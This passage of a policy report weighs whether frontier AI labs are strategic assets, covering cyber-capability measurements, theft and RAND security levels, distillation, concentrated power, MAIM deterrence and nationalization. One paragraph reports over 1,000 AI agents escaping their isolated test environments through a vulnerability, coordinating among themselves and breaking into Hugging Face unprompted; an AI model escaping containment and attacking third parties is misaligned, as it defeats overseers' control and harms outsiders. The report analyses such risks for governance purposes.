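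Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence is different because it could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. A lead of a few months would then matter as much as a lead of decades did before, and the history of radar or the atomic bomb would be a poor guide. If he is right about the speed, the premise is sound. But the speed is a forecast, and the case for a crash program is much weaker if progress is slower.

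### The dangerous-capability argument

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and a co-author from the other party made a different case in May 2026. Ball (2026), in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, wrote that AI already poses immediate risks to national security and that the country lacks a strong plan for them. For cyberattacks, which have the best public evidence, the argument goes like this:

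1. The most capable models can carry out serious cyberattacks, or soon will.
2. Most of the victims would be people outside the company that built the model.
3. Competition discourages any one company from holding a dangerous model back.
4. Outsiders can't reliably check what the companies say about their models.
5. Therefore the makers should not govern these models alone.

The first premise was the easiest to attack a few years ago, but Britain's AI Security Institute now measures how quickly it is becoming true. The institute gives models hacking tasks and rates the difficulty of each by how long a human expert would need. In December 2025 it reported that the length of the tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace, the limit would rise from one hour to nearly three in a year. In May 2026 the institute found that the newest models exceeded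 its earlier trend.

These results come from tests, and a simulated network usually has no defenders watching it. On a real network, a model that needs several attempts to complete a long task may get caught on the first. The same limits apply to tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. But there was also an attack outside the laboratory in 2026. WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated test environments through a software vulnerability, in an incident that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents divided up roles and exchanged information. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so the incident is evidence of poor control as well as skill.

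The third premise is now more open to dispute. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, argues that a company worried about its own unreleased models needs nobody's permission to slow down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a "collective action problem", since competitors carry on if one company stops. He added that Anthropic had slowed down several times, but did not tell WYSO what it slowed, when or for how long, so his answer gives outsiders little to judge by. Sacks has a point if a lab can pause without serious harm to its business, but voluntary restraint won't last long if the lab loses customers and staff each time.

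Clark also said that no third party can validate what Anthropic says. This is slightly overstated, because the British institute and CAISI both test models before release, though only with the companies' consent. The argument is therefore a good reason to give an outside examiner a right of access, but not to choose an intelligence service as that examiner. The British institute, which produced the best public measurement of the danger, belongs to the science department.

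Security agencies can add knowledge of threats to what testing institutes measure. If a test shows that a model can find a flaw in a water company's software, an intelligence service may know that a foreign state is already looking for flaws there. After the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October 2026, Clayton said that the main worries about advanced AI concern digital infrastructure and the services that depend on it, including water, electricity and defense, and that superintelligence "amplifies" existing threats (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). CISA and the NSA already worked to protect such services before frontier AI existed.

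### The dependency argument

Pete Hegseth's statement that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon is the best-known expression of the dependency argument, which needs these steps:

1. Military and intelligence work increasingly depends on frontier models.
2. Only a few companies can supply them.
3. Any of these companies may refuse, fail or suffer a cutoff, and the agencies could not replace it in time.
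4. Therefore the state needs more power over the companies than a customer has.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier can refuse, but it is much weaker evidence that the agencies could not find a replacement. The Pentagon had agreements with three other labs, and Trump thought six months was enough to phase Claude out. The government presumably expected to manage without Anthropic when it banned the company. But the NSA reportedly began deploying Mythos in April, after the ban, which suggests that at least one agency saw no adequate substitute for that model.

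The damage from a refusal also depends on where the model runs. Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov once the Pentagon had it running, so refusing new terms threatened the Pentagon's access to future models more than its current operations. The Pentagon could reduce that risk further through ordinary purchasing, by requiring a supplier to leave a working copy in place for a year after a contract ends or by keeping two suppliers' models ready for each important task.

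Even a willing supplier may become unable to deliver. Ding and Dafoe note that relying on a single domestic supplier can create the same kind of risk as relying on foreign ones, if a natural disaster or cyberattack could disable it. The labs also depend on suppliers of their own. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Taiwan does most of the manufacturing and packaging of AI chips, and bringing the supply chains home would take years. Government control of a lab would not protect its chip supply from a blockade of Taiwan. The report also warns that Chinese-made components in data centers could hide tools for spying or sabotage.

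More state power does not always make supply more secure. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June caused the longest interruption to Anthropic's best models in 2026. The Cipher Brief complains that China can put its technology sector to work for its military immediately, while the United States has to pass a bill first. The Defense Production Act already gives the president part of that power, though its reach over AI models is uncertain. A better reason to change the law would be a case in which an agency needed a model, could not get it from any supplier on acceptable terms, and could not have planned for the gap. The public record of 2026 contains no clear case of that kind.

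### The formula applied to labs

Ding and Dafoe's formula, which multiplies importance, externality and rivalry between states, gives a way to weigh these arguments together.

Frontier labs score high on importance. Intelligence and defense agencies use their models, the cyber results show that the models are increasingly able to do harm, and Ding and Dafoe group AI with electricity as a technology that can change most of the economy. They add that such technologies usually take decades to spread, so much of the labs' importance lies in the future.

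The externality is high too. A lab does not pay for the damage when someone else uses its model to attack a hospital, and it cannot collect all the gains when thousands of other firms become more productive. The cost of competing also keeps the field small, and a country that lost its leading labs would have to spend enormous sums to rebuild them. The same cumulative logic makes aircraft engines strategic, and it is the strongest reason to regard the labs as strategic.

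Rivalry between states is the doubtful part of the case for a larger role for security agencies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by about four months, and that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. If other countries gain the same capabilities that quickly, being ahead gives a state less of an advantage over its rivals.

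The value chosen for rivalry can greatly change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that importance and externality each score 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an American lead would last for many years, rivalry might be 0.8 and the product of the three scores about 0.65. If others would catch up within months, rivalry might be 0.2 and the product about 0.16, a quarter as much.

The true value could be higher than the short lags suggest, for two reasons. Epoch compares publicly available models, but a lab may be using a better one internally, and outsiders don't know how far ahead it is. A lead of a few months can also matter a great deal in hacking, because the side that has the better model first can find flaws in a rival's networks, or repair its own, before the rival can do the same.

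The dangerous-capability argument is weaker if anyone can download a comparable model four months later, because control over the American labs would then only delay a danger that everyone faces. Clayton himself warned in October that people can use open models for "nefarious" purposes once developers release them. The delay would still be worthwhile if defenders used it to repair important software. That would be a job for CISA and its counterparts abroad, which would need early access to the models more than authority over the companies.

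### Weights, chips and staff

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that their framework leaves open how broadly to apply the word "strategic". In the 1980s, Washington mistakenly applied it to the whole machine tool industry, when only some products, such as grinders for ceramics, came mainly from Japan. To avoid repeating that mistake, this report scores a lab's main assets separately. The scores below are judgments, and another analyst could reasonably change some of them.

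| | Importance | Externality | Rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High | High | High at first, falling within months |
| Chips | High | High | High for years |
| Staff | High | Moderate | High, but people can move |

New model weights can give a state an edge until others train something as good. Their strategic value therefore resembles that of fresh intelligence more than that of an oil field. It makes sense to guard the newest weights heavily, and much less sense to guard those of a model that open competitors have matched. (Theft is a reason for state help even where the other arguments fail, and it raises questions of its own.)

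Chips keep their value as a strategic asset for longer. A chip in one country's data center is unavailable to every other country, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Even after a model's weights spread, a state with more chips can run more copies of it. But using this advantage involves a trade-off. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment. Refusing to sell it to China slows Chinese chipmakers, but it can also shift sales to European and Japanese competitors and leave American firms with less money for research. A trade department has to weigh this, and a security agency may give the lost sales too little weight.

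Labs already pay a great deal to keep good researchers, which removes part of the externality for staff. The remaining part is the country's gain when a researcher arrives from abroad with an education that another state paid for, and its loss when one leaves. Much of a team's knowledge is also hard to steal. Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth aircraft, where know-how is spread so widely across an organization that a rival could not get it by taking blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. This is a reason to keep teams together and make them want to stay. Aschenbrenner's project would work against that in some respects, since he expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. These conditions might protect the weights but drive away some of the people who could build the next models.

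### From "strategic" to "security agencies should take charge"

If labs, or at least their newest weights and their chips, deserve a high score, then by Ding and Dafoe's account they need attention from the highest levels of the state. The president and Congress can give that attention through a trade department, a science agency, a regulator or an intelligence service, and the formula gives no reason to choose one over another.

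Ding and Dafoe include individual military organizations among the bodies that neglect wider interests. Their best example is the Pentagon's attempt to standardize its software. By the mid-1980s its weapons systems used some 400 programming languages and variants, so it promoted a common one, Ada. The Air Force sent nobody to a conference on common standards, and the budget of the office in charge of Ada never rose above $7 million. Ada also moved military programmers away from commercial software, which was improving much faster. One Pentagon executive later said that standardizing on any existing language would have worked better. A defense agency in charge of frontier AI could make the same mistake if it cut a lab off from the civilian customers and researchers who help improve its models.

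Some historical examples also favor the military. The Pentagon paid for ARPAnet, which grew into the internet, although its planners did not foresee what civilians would do with the network. Ding and Dafoe also cite a study of six technologies with uses across the economy, which found that large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up their commercial development. These cases support long-term government spending, including by the defense ministry, more than they support government control of companies.

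People who agree that frontier AI labs are strategic assets disagree about what should follow. Aschenbrenner wants a national security project, while Richards and Arrington describe frontier AI as strategically important and argue for independent oversight. An overseer would be less independent if it also bought the models or wanted to use them against other states.

The Trump administration has not settled how to divide the work between security and civilian agencies. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who normally deals with consumer protection and competition. At its first meeting, the force assigned a study of AI risks to the president's science advisers, under Sacks, and set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability.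 Much of this work is civilian, even though an intelligence chief helps lead the force. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to recommend the federal government's role in overseeing AI, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

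## Do AI labs need the state's help against theft?

Someone who rejects a national AI project may still want the government to help protect the labs from theft. If a company's newest model is stolen, the company bears only part of the damage, and the rest falls on the people the thief uses the model against. The company therefore has reason to spend less on security than would be best for the country. How much the state should help depends on what a thief could take and who is trying to take it.

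### What a thief would gain

Stolen weights save a rival the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Thieves also escape the lab's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals. They still need chips to run the model, and their copy doesn't improve when the lab releases a better one.

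*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reports that better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years behind needs eight times as much computing power for the same result. A stolen method can also improve several generations of models, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

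Methods range from those that take tens of thousands of lines of code to those that can be explained in a short conversation. Ding and Dafoe give the example of stealth aircraft, where kidnapping engineers would not have given a rival the know-how. This example applies better to the methods that need a lot of code than to the short ideas.

Stolen chip designs would save a rival years of work, but the rival would also need a factory that can make the chips, and American export controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to deny China such factories. Staff know what a lab tried and abandoned, and a rival can get much of this knowledge legally by hiring them, provided they don't bring trade secrets with them.

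### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study introduced the scale that labs and officials now use to rate the security of model weights. Each successive security level (SL) corresponds to a more capable attacker and includes the defenses of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
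| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but better access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

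The study draws on interviews with about thirty experts and lists 38 ways to get at weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. According to the RAND (2024) press release, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a lab's machine learning software, while a top state attacker would have more than an 80 percent chance. These are rough expert judgments about an average technology company with basic defenses.

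At SL3, a lab reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and requires those people to use software that resists copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines. If a model fills two terabytes and the hardware lets out ten gigabytes a day, copying it would take 200 days, which gives the lab time to notice the theft. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure, which some considered very useful and others both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

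SL5 requires isolating stored weights from all outside networks, protection equivalent to that of Top Secret intelligence, and eight independent layers of defense. Copies of the weights that serve customers can't be isolated this way, and RAND wanted more research on how to protect them. RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

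There are good reasons to think AI labs need the state's help against theft. The most capable states have attack methods years ahead of public knowledge. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by such states that they knew of had never become public, so a lab that learns only from published incidents will miss many of them. A lab also can't grant its staff government security clearances.

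The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, the state's help would achieve less than the scale suggests.

### Where the labs stand in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the rating came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council employee who has since examined how the two companies protect their models, said neither was fully at SL3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

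Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. It also said it limits what it publishes about its defenses to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking whether the rating is unfair. OpenAI called the protection of its models a core priority and said it uses several layers of defense, including AI, according to the Cypriot outlet Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*. Outsiders can't judge from that description which attackers those layers would stop.

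The exact rating is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the labs lack the security needed to stop a determined state attacker. According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the required level. Companies seldom disclose such weaknesses voluntarily, but this admission also supports Anthropic's view that protecting models requires cooperation with governments.

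The same August report describes a much simpler failure, in which contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took the weights. Fixing that kind of flaw requires better control of suppliers, which a company can manage without an intelligence service's help.

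### Proven, charged and alleged cases

The clearest proven case concerns chips and data centers. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding (not the Jeffrey Ding who wrote about strategic assets), a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, he copied thousands of pages to a personal account, including details of Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into a supercomputer. To convict him of espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. He was an insider with ordinary access, and SL3 should stop thieves of that kind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include software that detects and blocks such copying in their own third level. They think labs can reach that level within a normal corporate structure.

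Model weights have also leaked online, including those of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French lab Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks appear to have started with people who had legitimate access, and neither is known to have involved a spy.

In October 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer then working for OpenAI, whom they accuse of hiding a sophisticated recording device in one of the company's offices. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, reports that, according to the complaint, staff often met there to discuss government work, product plans and strategic decisions. Jay Clayton said the incident "shows the lengths that people will go to" to supplant American leadership, but prosecutors have yet to prove either the act or the motive he assumes. If the accusation is true, the device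 could have captured plans and short technical ideas, which a lab can lose even if its model weights are secure.

The New York Times reported in December 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, had run a secret operation for at least two years to help Chinese companies obtain advanced AI chips and to gather intelligence on the industry. According to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Çin'in gizli çip operasyonu deşifre oldu*, the minister, Chen Yixin, allegedly set up a working group for this purpose that reports directly to him. No court has tested these claims. Much of the alleged operation consists of smuggling chips, which does not require stealing from a lab.

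None of these cases shows a foreign state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. This is only weakly reassuring, because the most skillful operations are the least likely to become public.

### Copying a model by using it

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. It opens accounts, asks the model many well-chosen questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and labs also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The rival doesn't get the weights, and still needs chips and a reasonably good model to train.

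In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Elon Musk replied that Anthropic had itself stolen training data on a massive scale. The company had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That gives the charge of hypocrisy some force but has no bearing on whether the Chinese labs did what Anthropic says. A better objection is that the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying improved the Chinese models. The accusation also relies largely on Anthropic's own account records, which outsiders can't inspect.

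Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) treats distillation as one of seven areas of harm. Only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved one of the company's Fable or Mythos-class models.

Guarding weights does little against this kind of copying, because customers can collect a model's answers without access to its weights. RAND's third level limits how many requests one account can make, but a copier can use more accounts. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary work. Labs can verify customers' identities and warn one another about suspicious patterns, and agencies could tell them which customers are fronts for foreign companies. Barring all foreigners would be a much cruder solution, as the June 2026 access order showed.

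### What agencies could add, and what it would cost

Gupta reports that Rosen wants the labs to have access to classified threat assessments and the government's security expertise. An intelligence service that has watched a foreign unit break into a defense contractor could tell a lab which equipment to replace before the same unit targets the lab. It could also check job applicants against records that employers can't see. If a lab suspects that an employee is working for a foreign state, the lab can do little more than fire the employee, while the FBI can investigate the network behind that person.

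Government agencies also have trouble protecting themselves. In December 2026 American officials suspected China-linked hackers of breaching several government systems, including some at the FBI and the CIA. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the CIA system was unclassified and that investigators did not yet know whether the hackers had obtained particularly sensitive information. China denied involvement. CISA has lost staff to job cuts and has not had a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. The labs have more to gain from learning what agencies know about attackers than from letting agencies run the labs' systems.

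The burden of vetting and secrecy falls mostly on researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a separate five-level security scale for training methods. The fourth level includes strict rules on international travel, reports on personal relationships, and reviews of publications and social media. The fifth adds government clearance or an equivalent check for certain methods, bans remote work on them, and provides on-site living quarters.

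A clearance requirement would exclude most foreign researchers, because the United States normally grants clearances only to its citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 people who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China made up 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those who had earned theirs in the United States. A lab that excluded such people from its best work would slow itself down, and any who left for competitors abroad would take their experience with them.

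Separating teams limits what one spy can learn, but it also makes it harder for AI researchers to combine ideas from several areas, as they often need to. Rosen expects isolated systems and tighter limits on access to slow the improvement of models. Reviews before publication would delay or block some papers, including some that outside researchers could use to check a lab's safety claims.

The experts in the later RAND study mostly accepted that the strictest measures would be costly, but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Most of those from the intelligence community considered shielded rooms and similar physical defenses essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned them. The intelligence veterans may know more about state attacks, or they may favor these defenses because they are used to working in such rooms.

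A lab can protect some assets at a higher level than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at the fourth level but its methods only at the second. This seems a good compromise for most labs. Weights sit on servers, so a lab can isolate them while restricting relatively few people, but protecting every method would restrict almost everyone. A few unusually valuable methods may justify stronger protection.

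### Protection or control

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more about security and "should frankly be required to". A requirement makes sense because theft also harms outsiders, and a lab that pays for strong security on its own gives careless competitors an advantage. A legal minimum for protecting the newest weights, with inspectors to test the protections, would remove that advantage. This would be a narrow form of control because, apart from checks on customers suspected of distillation, the risk of theft gives the state no reason to decide who may use a model, what the model may refuse to do or who owns the company.

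Public money and classified knowledge could help labs meet a higher security standard without changing who runs them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest level of the scale he helped create. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from 2026, begins to turn that level into requirements for data centers.

But protection at this level gives the protector leverage. An agency that clears a lab's staff and approves its buildings can halt the lab's work by withdrawing its approval. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon threatened the company over two contract terms. RAND also warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and that labs will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. Congress could reduce the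 government's leverage by assigning clearances and inspections to an agency that doesn't buy the models, and by letting a lab challenge the loss of its approval in court.

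## What are the objections, and does the form of involvement matter?

An agency that can halt a lab's work by withdrawing a clearance already has a good deal of power over it. Critics of a larger state role fear that agencies will escape democratic control, that rival states will mistake AI policy for a weapons program, that researchers will leave, and that politicians will use the models against their opponents. How serious these dangers are depends heavily on the kind of involvement. A testing institute with a right to examine models raises few of them, while a secret government lab raises nearly all.

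### Concentrated power

A president who tries to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to hold the streets, analysts to find opponents and clerks to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. A leader might deploy systems that obey only him, or a few people might gain sole access to abilities that nobody else can match, such as military planning or hacking. An intelligence agency would have that kind of sole access if it took a lab's best model into a classified program, and Congress and the courts could do little about uses they didn't know about.

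In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht explains how such power could last. Printing spread through the Holy Roman Empire because no ruler was strong enough to stop it, but frontier AI depends on chips and large data centers that a modern state could control. A government with the best model could also use it to watch for anyone building another. Leicht expects the early steps to be undramatic. Officials without statutory authority would ask to be involved in security decisions, and the labs would agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them.

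Keeping control would be harder than getting it, because the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only about four months and an American agency has no authority over the Chinese labs that publish many of them. Leicht's scenario becomes more plausible if the leading model speeds up its owner's research enough to widen the gap.

Defenders of a larger state role reply that private labs concentrate power too, since a chief executive could gain sole use of a model and the public can't vote him out. This is true, but a company has competitors and no army, and a court can order it to stop. The danger is greatest when the same few people control both the best model and the state's means of force, so transferring control of the model from an executive to a general wouldn't help much.

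Leicht thinks governments will take more control of frontier AI whatever anyone says, so he wants to divide that power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside parties. The Super Intelligence Force divides power only partly in this way. It includes civilian as well as security officials, but gives Congress no share in its decisions.

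### Racing and the threat of sabotage

Rival governments draw conclusions from a lab's ties to its own government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports from June 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks and that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. Chinese analysts take this, together with Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values get in the way once AI becomes strategically important. American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. Each government then has a reason to tighten its ties with its own labs, which seems to confirm what the other believed.

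The essay finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. That absence is only weak evidence against secret work, but it suggests that American analysts are assuming more than they can show.

One possible reply is that Beijing already believes the American labs and government are closely connected, so a formal government role would change little. A better reply is that only governments can make binding agreements about AI and check that the other side keeps them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, possibly with China as a member, but a company can't create such a body. This second reply supports involving diplomats and a testing institute, but it doesn't make the NSA's use of Mythos look less threatening to Beijing.

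*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, based on the assumption that rivals will react violently. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, a data company that worked for both AI labs and the Pentagon.

The reasoning is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps make its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. Its rivals could not trust its promise to behave well, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centers. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect to gain by trying for dominance.

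MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but it calls for a state to act before its rival finishes an AI project, whereas a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterward. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. It treats "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers, as a clear reason for sabotage. To lower the risk of war, MAIM's supporters want governments to discuss their limits in advance, agree on ways to inspect data centers, and respond in steps.

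Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a single project modeled on the Manhattan Project because they think it would provoke rivals to attack. If they are right, Aschenbrenner's national project would invite the attack it was meant to prevent.

For MAIM to work, governments have to know how advanced their rivals' AI is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more and can't be photographed. The Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than they expected. A breakthrough could also come too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, and the breakthrough could come at any of them. Spying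 to measure a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistook this for a superintelligence project, an American attack would start a needless conflict. If Washington did not detect a new kind of model, deterrence would fail just when it was supposed to work.

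Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published Arnold's criticism and a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility is a danger in any race for superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They also say that most forecasts put months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. For example, no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

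The first part of this reply is only partly convincing. Governments may well misjudge each other in any race, but under MAIM they would prepare sabotage in advance and regard it as legitimate, which makes it easier for a false alarm to lead to an attack. The threshold is also a problem because automation of AI research is likely to arrive gradually. The Cairo Review's essay warns that there will be no single moment like the first nuclear test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. West Point's Modern War Institute questions the common assumption that great powers would recognize the critical point before superintelligence arrived.

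RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different objection: a state loses its program whether it gives the program up or rivals destroy it, so the threat gives a determined government little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a government would still have to spend heavily on hardening its data centers, which would slow it down. That may be true, but rivals would then use more violent sabotage against the hardened data centers.

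A single national project would probably not reassure a rival, even though it would be easier to watch than a dozen private labs. Merging the labs would be the clearest sign of a bid for dominance, and it would put everything worth attacking in a few places. A rival could learn something about American progress from tests published by a civilian institute, which would not signal such a bid, although the rival might suspect that the best model had been left out.

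### Lost competence

A government that takes over a steel mill gets a working mill, but jhallard argues that a frontier lab is different because nobody has a reliable recipe for the next model. Researchers choose settings for a training run partly by instinct, and sometimes can't explain why an experiment worked. A few specialists can determine whether a lab leads or trails. Meta hired researchers from its competitors with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but had still not caught up when he wrote in early 2026.

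These people can leave easily. California law doesn't let employers bind them with non-compete agreements, many are already rich, and some chose their lab for its principles. In jhallard's scenario, the government compels a lab to remove a model's refusals, and the lab takes twice as long as usual to do it. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers resign within a month, and investors begin to doubt that the company can keep control of its technology. The lab can no longer raise the enormous sums it has promised for computing power, so the government rescues it in return for board seats and ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

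jhallard's scenario is a thought experiment, and its financial part doesn't match the one real case so far, in which Anthropic's reported valuation stayed high after the Pentagon excluded the company. But Anthropic went through only the first steps of the scenario. Nobody forced its staff to retrain Claude, so we can't infer much from the case about how researchers would respond if that happened.

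Schneier and Sanders, whose plan for public ownership is discussed below, point out that American national laboratories have produced major advances in spaceflight and nuclear power. Scientists have worked for the state willingly when they believed in the purpose. This fits jhallard's own view that many researchers care more about a mission than another million dollars. A public lab that recruited volunteers could therefore succeed where a seized company would fail.

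His objection may also weaken with time. Labs are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard concedes that a company with 15 executives and mostly automated research would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people. A government that waited might then get control without driving anyone away. That would remove the practical obstacle to state control, but it would also make concentrated power more dangerous, because the lab would no longer depend on employees who could refuse to cooperate.

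### Political misuse and weaker innovation

Adam Thierer objects to state control on free-market grounds in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition reveals which ideas work. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would decide which companies to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses were desirable. A private investor who backs the wrong approach loses money while others try alternatives, but a government that makes the same mistake may lead the whole industry in the wrong direction. Thierer also sees a threat to free speech, since the public increasingly uses models to write, summarize and answer questions.

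There is some evidence that politicians want to influence what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral. A president who appointed the head of a state lab could influence its models more directly than a purchasing rule allows. The California court's finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech is stronger evidence of misuse, although the D.C. Circuit read the government's motives differently.

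Private owners can misuse a model as well. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. Users who disliked this could switch to a competitor, which they couldn't do if the government ran the only frontier model. The number of suppliers therefore matters more here than who owns any one of them.

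Thierer's argument about innovation is strongest against a state monopoly and weaker against a government that funds research or runs one lab among several. The ARPAnet, for example, was built with public money, and private companies later built on it. The AI industry is also not fully open to competition now, because only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. Thierer would answer that a few competing companies are still better than a state monopoly. He accepts that AI may need some rules and prefers taxes and regulations that apply generally, which would allow for an independent examiner but not for a government share in the labs.

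### Who is talking about nationalization, and why

The idea of taking over the labs reached a wide audience in early 2026, partly because two technology executives, neither of them neutral, brought it up.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered questions online on 28 February, the day after his company agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" but that this did not seem likely on the current course (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He added that he dreaded AI companies acting as if they outranked the government.

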